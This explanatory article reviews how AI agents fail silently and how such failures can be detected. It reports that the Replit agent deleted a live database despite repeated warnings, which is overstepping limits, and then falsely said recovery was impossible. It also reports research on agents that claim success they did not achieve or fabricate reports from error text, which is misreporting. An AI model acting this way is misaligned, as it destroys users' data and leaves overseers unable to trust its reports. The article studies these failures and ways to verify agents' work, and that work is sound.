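The other incident involved Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. He was building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. The app used the same database for testing and for live data. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, one reason it gave was that it had panicked at empty query results. If so, the failure began with an ambiguous empty reply, but a model's later account of its own motives is weak evidence.

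The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. This false report of failure could have done as much harm as a false report of success, because a user who believed it would not have tried to recover the data. Replit's introductory documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback also reverts database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it apparently had no source for its claim.

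Replit soon announced separate databases for testing and live use, and gave the agent access to the documentation. The separation limits what a mistaken agent can destroy. Neither change provides a way to check whether the agent's reports are true.

### How often agents falsely claim success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report success when the database shows none, using recorded runs from two benchmarks. The larger set has 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The eight models include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, the benchmark compares the final state of its simulated world with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed this test.

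Advani sorted the failures by matching the agent's closing message against two sets of text patterns. One set matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or a refund of a stated sum. The other matches admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Advani classed a run as a false success if its message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. In a sample of 200 unambiguous runs, human labels agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time.

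| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success (% of failures) | False success (% of all runs, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 10 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 10 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 0.4 |

The patterns check only the agent's message and the benchmark scores only the overall outcome, so a true message can be labelled a false success. For example, if the shop's policy forbids a refund but the agent pays it and truthfully reports the payment, the run fails and the message matches the first set of patterns. The patterns may also have missed some false successes among the fifth of all failures that were ambiguous.

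The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length. Advani read that model's reasoning and found explanations of why the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end they record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so their messages don't need to be interpreted. Advani kept the two agent designs that sometimes record "fail" and compared each recorded status with the result of the benchmark's own tests. Of the 1,879 runs that failed the tests and had a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

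That percentage leaves out 1,042 runs in which these agents stopped without recording anything. If those also count as failures, the share falls to about 49%, close to the airline and retail figures. In Advani's counts, all 454 reports of failure were true, but about 71% of the 2,014 reports of success were false. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old, and current ones would complete many more of these tasks.

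False success made up 88.2% of the failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. Typically, the agent read data several times, changed nothing, and then recorded success.

### A customer who can check

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the simulated customer depends on the agent's account of them. The telecom tasks have dual control, which means that the customer can also change settings, in this case on a simulated phone. The customer can check on the phone whether the connection works, and can contradict the agent if it wrongly announces that mobile data is back.

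The 3% rate in telecom fits this explanation but does not prove it. Advani warns that telecom is the only such domain, has only 15 false successes, and differs from the other domains in more than who can act. Agents may also be more likely to hand a technical problem to a human, and a handoff counts as an honest failure.

The text patterns may also have contributed. Several of them refer to refunds, bookings and orders, so they could miss a false claim that the customer's data connection works, and the failure would count as ambiguous. This cannot explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline figure. A better test would run the same airline tasks twice, once with a customer who can open the booking and once with a customer who cannot.

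### Language models as judges

Companies that run many agents often have another language model read each transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) and measured their performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

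On tau2-bench, the best score for any judge with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Instructions to check five criteria or go through the transcript step by step did not improve on this. Three of the judges also received the full task specification with the list of expected actions, and the best of them reached 0.632. With about 100 runs of each kind, these scores are uncertain by roughly 0.08 either way, so the ranking of prompts is unreliable.

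The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. When Advani paired false successes with honest failures, the judges gave the false success the higher suspicion score in only 18% to 30% of pairs, so they generally rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious. Since both kinds of run had failed, a judge that could identify the outcome would have rated them alike.

The best judge's AUROC on AppWorld was 0.54, but this is much weaker evidence about judge performance than it appears. Advani gave the judges 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have given every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

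The tau2-bench result is therefore the evidence against judges. It agrees with the result for the early version of Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor, which rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. None of Advani's judges is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so stronger models might do better, but they would still be reading a transcript without independent evidence of what is in the database.

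### Detecting false success from word counts

Advani's alternative to a judge is a small statistical classifier. It counts the words and word pairs in a transcript, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from past runs which of them are associated with false success. One version uses logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each term, and another uses a large set of decision trees. Advani also trained DeBERTa, a language model small enough to run with little compute. The decision-tree version takes about a millisecond per transcript, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

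| Test on tau2-bench | Logistic regression (AUROC) | Decision trees (AUROC) | DeBERTa (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs of familiar tasks | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| New tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| New models | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| New domain (airline to retail or the reverse) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

The classifiers carried over well to new models, though their training data included other models' attempts at the same tasks. They did much worse in a new domain, where customers and agents use different words. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised logistic regression's score to 0.827 but lowered the decision trees' score to 0.538. A company would therefore have to label some of its own failures before using such a detector.

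Even the score of about 0.83 on new tasks may overstate how well the method works. Telecom accounts for 44% of the true successes in the corpus but only 2% of the false ones. A rule that recognized telecom conversations and labeled them all safe would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 without detecting any false claim. That advantage disappears when the classifier is trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, which may partly explain the drop.

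The classifiers also benefit from Advani's definition of false success. Every false success contains a claim of completion, whereas a true success can end with a correct refusal or a handover. A classifier can therefore score higher by detecting that claim. Masking the 30 most important terms hardly changed the results, but the remaining words can still reveal that the agent refused.

Advani suggests having a person review the most suspicious runs. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Advani compares the 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the two figures come from sets of runs with different proportions of false successes. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and almost half of the judge's. When almost half the runs are false successes, flagging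 10% of the runs cannot catch much more than a fifth of the false successes. The classifier still has a higher AUROC, which does not depend on this proportion, but its lead is smaller than the comparison of 72% with 13% suggests.

The classifier's score of 0.953 on AppWorld has a different problem, which is that the test included no true successes. The classifier learned to separate false successes from failures the agent reported, which amounts to predicting whether the agent recorded "success" or "fail". A monitoring program can read that record directly. It needs a classifier to tell false records of success from true ones.

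A detector that relies on an agent's wording can also fail when the wording changes. In a small test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, which turned the runs into false successes. The decision trees changed their verdict to false success for only 10 of them. Advani concludes that important uses probably require checking the agent's actions directly against the outside system.

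### Comparing the final records

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment for agents that do office work. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support. Each task starts from known records, and a simulated user reveals some details only if the agent asks for them. After the conversation, ordinary code checks the records the agent left behind.

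Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. A grader that reads only the final message might pass this run. ThinkingBox requires the preference to appear in the booking and the support ticket to be closed with the right resolution. It does not prescribe an order of tool calls, because an agent can reach the same result in several ways.

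Each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of its runs, but completed only 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in nearly as many runs (65.36%), but completed only 25.25% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of its runs.

The two leading models therefore fail in different ways. Claude Opus 5 does some tasks reliably and fails others repeatedly. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete all 20 attempts on about one task in 3,500, far fewer than it actually did. GPT-5.4 is less predictable on a given task. It succeeded at least once on 91.12% of tasks, so retrying often works, provided that something outside the agent can check which attempt succeeded.

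On average across 14 models, 79.9% of failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share was over 96%. Some agents continued as if the failed action had worked, as Gemini CLI did after it failed to create the folder. In another 10.3% of failures, the tool worked but the agent made the wrong change, for example to the wrong record. Li and colleagues did not count how many failed runs ended with a claim of success, so their results cannot be compared directly with Advani's rate.

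### The end-to-end argument

The case for checking the final state is older than AI agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers where in a layered system designers should place a function such as reliable delivery. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk, a computer's memory, the copying software or the network can damage the file. Checking every packet of data that crosses the network removes only the last of these threats.

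The copying program therefore needs a check of its own:

1. It computes a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents, from the original.
2. After the transfer, it reads the finished copy back from the second computer's disk and computes the checksum again.
3. If the two numbers differ, it sends the file again.

Checks inside the network can save time by catching errors early, but they cannot replace the program's final comparison. Saltzer, Reed and Clark describe a network at MIT that checked packets on each link between machines, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But one machine between the links occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data inside its memory, where no link check applied. This gradually corrupted an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them with old printouts by hand.

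"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" points out that a network can confirm that a message has reached another computer, but the sender usually wants to know whether that computer acted on it. An agent's statement that it has processed a refund has the same weakness as the network's confirmation, because it comes from a layer between the customer and the payment system. Only a check that is designed for the purpose of the request, and can read the result, can establish whether the refund exists.

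In the quiet-room task, the check catches the false claim whether the cause was a lost request, a false reply from a tool or a mistake by the model. This is its main advantage over the other remedies, most of which address only one class of fault. But stale reads can still make the check give the wrong result.

The Gemini CLI incident shows a limit of the argument. A file copy can start again because the original is still on the first computer, but Gupta's agent was moving the only copies. A check at the end would have found one file where there had been several, but could not have recovered the others. When an action is irreversible, a check between steps can prevent loss as well as save time. Verifying that the folder existed before moving anything would have saved the files, as postcondition checks on single actions are meant to do.

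It can also be hard to decide where to check for success. A refund in the shop's database only records that the bank should pay the customer, and the bank may reject the transfer. ThinkingBox checks no further than the database because its simulated world has no bank. A real shop would have to compare its records with the bank's, perhaps days later.

### When the correct state is hard to specify

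Checking the final state requires someone to specify the correct state in advance. Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes they could not verify, so their benchmark contains only work that suits this method. It can't be used to estimate what share of office work can be checked this way.

Microsoft adds that such tests work only if the benchmark controls the starting records and every way they can change. ThinkingBox can then compare a hash of the whole database with the expected one, which also exposes changes nobody asked for. In a live shop, other customers place orders while the agent works, so the whole database never matches a prepared answer. The shop can check only the records the task concerns, so it would confirm the $80 refund but might miss a second refund the agent issued on someone else's order.

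Software security is a harder case, because the requirement covers inputs that nobody has tried. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks on 150 tasks that required writing secure code or repairing a known weakness. All used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers ran the available functional tests on the results, looked for weaknesses with a security scanner and a scoring rule for dangerous combinations of code, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

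Among 1,030 valid runs, Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 in which the code passed its functional checks but was insecure. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of these cases, introduced a new weakness in 30.6%, and provided an inadequate defense in 21.2%.

In one task, a program built a command from outside input and ran it, so an attacker could insert commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. They checked the final state for correct output on those inputs, but security requires that no input does harm.

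The count of 170 probably misses some insecure code, because the researchers reviewed only what the scanner or the scoring rule had flagged. They also found that reviewer roles in some frameworks, which used the same language model, had not stopped the confirmed failures. This is weak evidence about how well those reviewers work, because any weakness they caught and corrected would not be among the 170. But a tester or reviewer that uses the same model as the code's author may miss the same errors.

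When code can check only part of a requirement, designers can separate the parts. The agent should also tell the hotel guest that a quiet room is subject to availability, and it can say this in many ways. ThinkingBox checks the booking with code and uses a language model only to check whether the reply contains that warning. This question is easier than the one Advani put to the judges, because the answer is in the reply and does not depend on the database. Only 30 of the 507 tasks include such questions.

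In other cases, only the person who made the request can judge the result. Saltzer, Reed and Clark give the example of a phone call, where losing a little sound is acceptable because a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. A hotel guest can likewise catch an error only with access to the booking, as the simulated phone customers have access to their phones. If the harness displays the booking record next to the agent's message, the guest can see before arriving that the field for special requests is empty.

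## Silent failures in one production system over eight weeks

In daily use, unlike in a benchmark, nobody has specified the correct final state of every task in advance, so a silent failure lasts until somebody notices it.

Operators of large cloud services had this problem before AI agents existed. In 2017 Peng Huang and colleagues described gray failure, in which a component deteriorates without stopping. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists random packet loss, unreliable disk access and leaking memory among their examples. A cloud service can replace a failed part with a spare, but only once it has detected the failure. The key feature of gray failure, according to Li and Huang's *Gray Failure* (2024), is differential observability, meaning that a system's failure detectors may miss problems its users experience. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives an example in which an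 overwhelmed firewall has kept users out for an hour, while test requests sent from inside the datacenter all succeed.

Gray failure is not a separate fault class. The users behind that firewall suffer ordinary omissions, which any of them could detect with a timeout. The monitor doesn't detect them because its requests don't pass through the firewall.

### One assistant and 22 incidents

Wei Wu, an independent researcher, has run a personal assistant on a single Mac since March 2026. It answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, keeps more than 1,100 notes, and has about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which send digests of papers and news. It runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, and mainly uses the model Qwen3-235B. *When Errors Become Narratives* covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Wu included an incident if it had a full written analysis and every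 automated indicator had stayed green while the system was failing.

Wu built the system, operates it and classified its failures. Claude helped write the code and the incident analyses, and drafted the paper. No independent person checked the classification. The repository is public, so others can check the individual incidents, but the percentages describe one system with an unusually attentive operator. Failures that were still silent when the study ended are missing from the data.

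Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by the way the error escaped notice.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1 | A standard text tool on macOS stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A function looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong on the live machine, and ran without its filter for five days |
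| Error swallowed or diluted | 5 | A used-up free quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Omitted operating step, or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the computer's schedule |

The fault classes of distributed computing describe something else, namely what the next component receives. One incident can therefore pass through several of them.

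### An error page becomes a news analysis

Every night, one job searches about 290 notes for connections. A model first extracts "signals" from the notes, and the job stores them in a cache. In a second call, a model looks for links between the signals. One night the user received an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models).

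| Link in the chain | What happened | Closest fault class |
|---|---|---|
| Note | Text copied from the web contained an invalid character | Value fault that software can detect |
| Request | The program writing the request stopped at that character, so only part of the request went out | Omission of part of a message |
| Reply | The adapter, which forwards requests to model providers, rejected it as "Bad JSON" | Refusal, close to fail-stop |
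| Cache | A logging function wrote the error message to the channel meant for results, and the job stored it as a signal | Value fault (wrong state transition) |
| Report | The model wrote about a crisis, and the system sent the text as a routine digest | Value fault (fabrication) |

The system had an explicit and accurate error message at the third link, but at the fourth, ordinary code stored the message as data instead of treating it as an error. Wu fixed the job at several points, but the decisive change was a single operator that sends log messages to the separate error channel. That change alone would leave a gap in the cache in place of the error text, so the job also needs a way to report missing signals.

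If the fix had only removed the invalid character, the next error message could have taken the same route. Wu distinguishes the trigger of an incident from the flaw that spreads it and the gap that hides it. He found that every recurrence in the study followed a fix that addressed only the trigger.

### A reserved file silences every reply

OpenClaw has a feature called heartbeat that can call the model at intervals to check for work. The tasks to check go in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, and OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* tells users to keep the file empty if they don't want these calls. When the file has content, OpenClaw instructs the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needs attention. The gateway, which passes messages between the model and the chat apps, deletes that acknowledgment before it reaches the user.

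After handling an alert, the agent saved a note in this control file that the task was complete. The write succeeded but changed how the whole system behaved, which makes it a value fault of the state-transition kind. The design was partly at fault because it let a general file tool write to a control file. From then on, the model answered every user message with the acknowledgment, which was another value fault because the reply was well formed but didn't answer the question. The gateway deleted each reply, which turned the fault into an omission.

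The user received nothing for 13 hours, as if the system had crashed, although every component was running as designed. A monitor that only checked whether the model was responding would have found nothing wrong. The system now intercepts any attempt by the agent to write to the file.

### A blocked backup and blocked diagnostic tools

The longest incident involved a backup to an external drive. By default, macOS denies programs started by its scheduler full access to the disk, so the backup failed with a permission error. Such a refusal is close to a fail-stop failure. Over several weeks, the operators tested and ruled out six explanations, including the drive's format, the ownership of its files and a loose connection.

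The tools that collected this data ran under the same restriction, so the operating system refused them too and they returned no output. The diagnostic scripts recorded the missing output as "normal/empty". The refusal became an omission and then a value fault, because the scripts had recorded a false statement about the drive. The operating system's log finally revealed the denials. The tools now record errors separately from results and label denials as such, which removes the ambiguity that agents face when an API returns an empty list.

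*When Errors Become Narratives* reports that this incident was silent for 60 days, but elsewhere describes the same period as a 60-day investigation, so the operators evidently knew for part of that time that the backup was failing. The figure measures how long the cause stayed hidden, so it isn't comparable with the 13 hours of the second incident.

Weeks before the operators found the cause of the backup problem, the assistant told the user to grant full disk access to the scheduling program. The user had asked an unrelated question about software architecture, and the model had picked up an old alert from the chat history. The advice happened to point towards the real cause, but Wu still counts it as a fabrication because nothing the model had read supported it.

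### Is "fail-plausible" a new kind of failure?

Fail-plausible failures belong to an old fault class, although Wu considers them specific to systems that contain language models. A well-formed but false report is a value fault, and Cristian's 1991 classification included those. One of Wu's four examples doesn't need a model. When the model call behind a weekly review failed, a script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had done its work. The reviews looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

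Language models widen the range of faults that can end this way. A program that expects a number will usually stop if it receives error text instead. A language model accepts any text and produces something that suits the task, so it can turn a refusal, a truncated file or an old alert into a fluent report. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested did this with permission errors in a minority of runs.

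Wu's comparison with gray failure needs a qualification, because users in a gray failure know that something is wrong. Here, a reader who believes the report of the platform crisis sees no sign of a failure, and the monitor doesn't detect one either. Moving the monitor closer to the user is the natural remedy for a gray failure, but it won't help here unless the monitor can also check the report against an independent source.

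### How the failures came to light

Wu estimates that a person looking at the output found about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks found almost none. Wu acknowledges that the second result is partly circular, because a failure that a test caught in time would never have become a silent incident.

In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) later labeled 24 incidents, including the original 22, and found that 16 had left no misleading text. So at most eight of the original 22 left any. If a person discovered about 15 of the 22, at least seven of those discoveries must have come from something other than reading misleading text, such as noticing that a message never arrived.

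*Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes two silent failures. In the first, a new daily job did not run at 22:30 because no one had remembered the last installation step, adding it to the computer's schedule. The user noticed after 48 hours. In the second, three jobs started without the settings that contained the user's phone number, so they addressed notifications to a placeholder. Three days passed before the user asked where the paper alerts were, and all 692 tests passed throughout that time.

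Both were omissions, and ordinary code could have detected them by comparing the messages that arrived with those that were due. Wu's system now compares its list of jobs with the computer's actual schedule and adds missing entries automatically. After a format mismatch caused it to add duplicate entries three times, Wu barred the audit from changing anything it inspects.

Wu also examined whether the automated checks in place at the time could have prevented the first 15 incidents. They could not have fully prevented any of them, though they might have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 cases, the checks had never covered the relevant aspect of the system. Checks added afterwards would block at least half of the problem from recurring in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

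Both figures are less informative than they look. Wu selected incidents during which every check kept passing, so a prevention rate near zero was almost guaranteed. The 87% is the judgment of the people who wrote the new checks. They partly tested it by recreating ten known incidents and six suspected weaknesses in the live code. The first attempt exposed gaps in the checks, but they eventually caught all 16.

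### Monitors that fail silently

A monitor's report that nothing is wrong can itself be a value fault. The program that ran Wu's automated checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran nothing and recorded a pass. This went on for months.

Wu discovered it by breaking the system on purpose. The rule for any new check is to introduce the problem it should detect, confirm that the alarm goes off, and then undo the damage. One new check stayed green during this test, and while looking for the reason, Wu found the other 67. In chaos engineering, engineers cause faults in a running service to see whether it can handle them. Wu extends the method to test whether the alarms detect the faults.

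A test has to run the fault through the real system. Wu later found a critical alert that was meant to fire when no language model was available. It searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert's test passed because whoever wrote it had put the phrase into the sample log.

Breaking things on purpose tests whether a monitor works that day, but the monitor may stop the next day. The usual protection is a heartbeat in the older sense, the regular "alive" message that failure detectors rely on. A watchdog is a program that raises an alarm when this message is overdue. Wu's watchdog crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. It now sends an alarm when it hits an error and regularly updates a small file, and a separate job checks the file's age.

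An alarm can't report a fault that disables it. When Wu's gateway went down for nine hours, three safeguards failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A program that should have kept the gateway running logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was working. Alerts about the gateway no longer pass through it, but the monitors still aren't fully independent of the assistant, because both run on the same computer and stop when it sleeps.

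### An automatic reader on trial

The October follow-up tried to automate some of the human reading. Each morning, a program that Wu calls the observer scans the assistant's recent output with five fixed rules, each derived from a past incident. One rule looks for error codes in text meant for the user, and another looks for claims of certainty that rest on a blog or social media post. If a rule finds a match, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation that does not appear in the text.

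In tests on stored examples, the rules raised no false alarms on four sound texts and caught all six known fabrications, which is unsurprising because Wu had written the rules from those cases. They missed all four fabrications of a new kind, such as an invented acceptance at a conference. Wu hopes the language model will catch new kinds, but by default it checks only text that a rule has already flagged, so it would not have checked those four.

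For the live trial, Wu borrowed a practice from experimental science called preregistration, which means fixing the decision rules before looking at the data. The observer ran for 26 days in shadow mode, with its verdicts appearing in a report but affecting nothing. Wu would activate it if it had no uncorrected pattern of false alarms, if it had found a real problem or at least stayed quiet, and if running it on quiet days cost almost nothing. It stayed quiet, and Wu switched it on in late July.

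A program that did nothing would have met these criteria. This was a real risk, because on the first live day the observer's verdicts could not affect any score, although it reported that they did. Planting a false digest in the live output would have been a stricter test, in keeping with Wu's own rule for new alarms.

The observer flagged nothing in the 12 live days that counted, so Wu reports its precision (the share of its accusations that are correct) as undefined rather than perfect. The analysis plan required this, which is a good reason to have one. According to the abstract, Wu fixed the rules of analysis before the live period began, but the paper itself dates them to 31 July, five days into it.

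By 5 October the observer had recorded another 56 live days without a verdict. In that time Wu found two defects in the nightly analysis that the rules had missed. In one, the model had invented a category of source reliability and rated a social media post too highly. In the other, nearly all the citations came from a single month. The live record so far is no catches and at least two misses. Wu turned both misses into new automatic checks.

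The observer also had ten silent failures during the study. It once read the first 2,000 characters of a complete text, found that its sample ended in the middle of a word, and reported the text as truncated. For about two months, its test programs wrote invented failures into its live records. A person or a deliberate audit uncovered nearly all of the ten failures.

### Where errors enter long agent runs

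Wu's incidents often began several steps before anything looked wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 95 failed runs from public collections, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure and followed it to the end of the run.

The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. Of the errors, 42% began as wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% as fabrications. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as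 verified.

Detection alone didn't help much. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next step but kept the false belief, which led it back into the same loop.

Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have observed each error and acted on it.

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached (%) |
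|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74 |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start of the task | 67 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 43 |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38 |

Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to recover 35 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

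These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers did not rerun any agent with a safeguard in place. The judge's first-place ranking calls for particular caution, because language models did poorly when Advani asked them to recognize false success. Claude did the annotation, and no human coded a sample for comparison. The collections do include human labels of the decisive mistake for 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those, the step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human label. Some disagreement is natural, since an error can enter well before the decisive mistake.

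A text search of the original logs, which doesn't depend on the annotation, showed that 26 of 58 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents, ended when a model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. As in Wu's weekly review, ordinary code turned a refusal into a false value. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the team's coordinator for 21 of the 25 failures, although the filter had rejected the coordinator's request. If the harness had printed the provider's error instead, the logs would have shown that these runs failed.

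## Withholding results that fail a consistency check

In the failed Magentic-One runs, the harness turned a refusal into a false answer. A harness that can detect a false answer can instead withhold it from the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, by Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, presents SilentGuard, which does this mainly for tools that count or list records. SilentGuard sends the tool a few extra queries, checks whether the replies are consistent, and withholds the result if they are not.

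### Wrong counts from public research APIs

The team first tested how working services respond to plausible mistakes. They sent each of 15 public research APIs an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered one, and two or three with a wrong filter name. For example, "organism=human" is a natural guess for the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), but the correct filter is "human[orgn]" inside the search text.

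Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count as a success. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. The count from iNaturalist, a site for nature observations, was only about 1.6 times the correct number, which a reader would be less likely to notice.

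Three APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six returned fewer records than the query requested, without reporting an error. Of the 15 APIs, 11 had at least one silent fault. Most of these faults were silent drops like those in SilentProbe. The team chose the mistakes, so the probes don't measure how often agents make them.

### The count identity

A wrong count looks like any other number, but counts from the same database have to fit together. Suppose a catalog of tissue samples has a filter A for tumor samples and a filter B for samples that passed quality control. Every tumor sample either passed or did not, so the following must hold:

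N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 120 samples are tumors and 30 of those passed the quality filter. A correct API returns 30 for the tumors that passed, 90 for those that did not, and 120 for all tumors, so the first two counts add up to the third. If the API ignores the quality filter, all three queries return 120 and the counts no longer add up. The harness can therefore detect the fault without having the correct answer.

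The same identity exposes other faults. If the API joins the conditions with "or" instead of "and", the first two counts add up to the whole catalog plus the tumor samples. With 400 samples in the catalog, the sum is 520 instead of 120. If the API adds one to every count, the harness gets 31 + 91 = 122, but the total is 121. When a query has more than two conditions, the harness repeats the test for each one, which takes two extra queries per condition.

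Dip and colleagues trace the check to metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu described in a 1998 technical report. A tester who does not know a program's correct output can still run it on several related inputs and compare the outputs. Rigger and Su used a similar relation in 2020 to find bugs in database engines. They divided the records into three groups, because a condition can be true, false or, when a value is missing, unknown.

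SilentGuard uses only two groups. If the quality field is blank for ten tumor samples, a database working as designed may return 30 and 80, and the identity fails even though there is no fault. The identity held on all 25 live queries the team tried, but that is a small sample.

### Release, withhold or warn

The count identity is an exact check, meaning that it holds for any API that applies its filters correctly. Other exact checks test whether every record in a list meets the filter, or whether a parameter's name appears in the API's published list. A learned check is based on a pattern in earlier results, such as a price that has always been positive, so a correct result may eventually fail it.

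SilentGuard handles each result as follows:

1. If the result passes its checks, the harness releases it unchanged.
2. If it fails a check, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result if that one passes.
3. If the new result fails an exact check, the harness withholds the value. It tells the agent what it could not verify and which other tool could redo the step.
4. If the new result fails only a learned check, the harness shows it to the agent with a warning.

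The harness estimates a learned check's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples on which the check has held. It withholds a result only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. In the tests, no learned check had more than 52 examples, so learned checks led only to warnings.

For counts, the harness also controls the final answer, accepting only a count that passed the check. If the agent submits any other count, the harness rejects up to two such submissions and then answers that the count cannot be determined. The accepted count must come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other query in the run, so an agent cannot satisfy the check by dropping a filter.

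### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The team built a benchmark, AgentOrchBench, to find out which part of this procedure matters. In each of its 36 main tasks, the agent must determine how many of 400 invented catalog records match two or three conditions. The catalog returns only counts, so the agent cannot inspect the records. Each of the six types of fault produces a well-formed success response and repeats on every call. The team tested seven open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-Ultra.

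The comparison separates three factors. Evidence is the result of the extra queries. Permission is an instruction telling the agent it may say that it cannot determine the count. Enforcement means the harness controls whether a suspect count can reach the user.

| Method | Evidence | Permission | Enforcement | Wrong, with faults (%) | Correct, no faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | No | No | No | 74.0 | 84.9 |
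| Prompt urging caution | No | Yes | No | 73.3 | 86.1 |
| Model as judge, harness blocks | No | Yes | Yes | 70.8 | 83.7 |
| Warning | Yes | No | No | 70.1 | 86.3 |
| Warning and permission | Yes | Yes | No | 18.2 | 83.5 |
| Model as judge, harness blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.1 | 81.7 |
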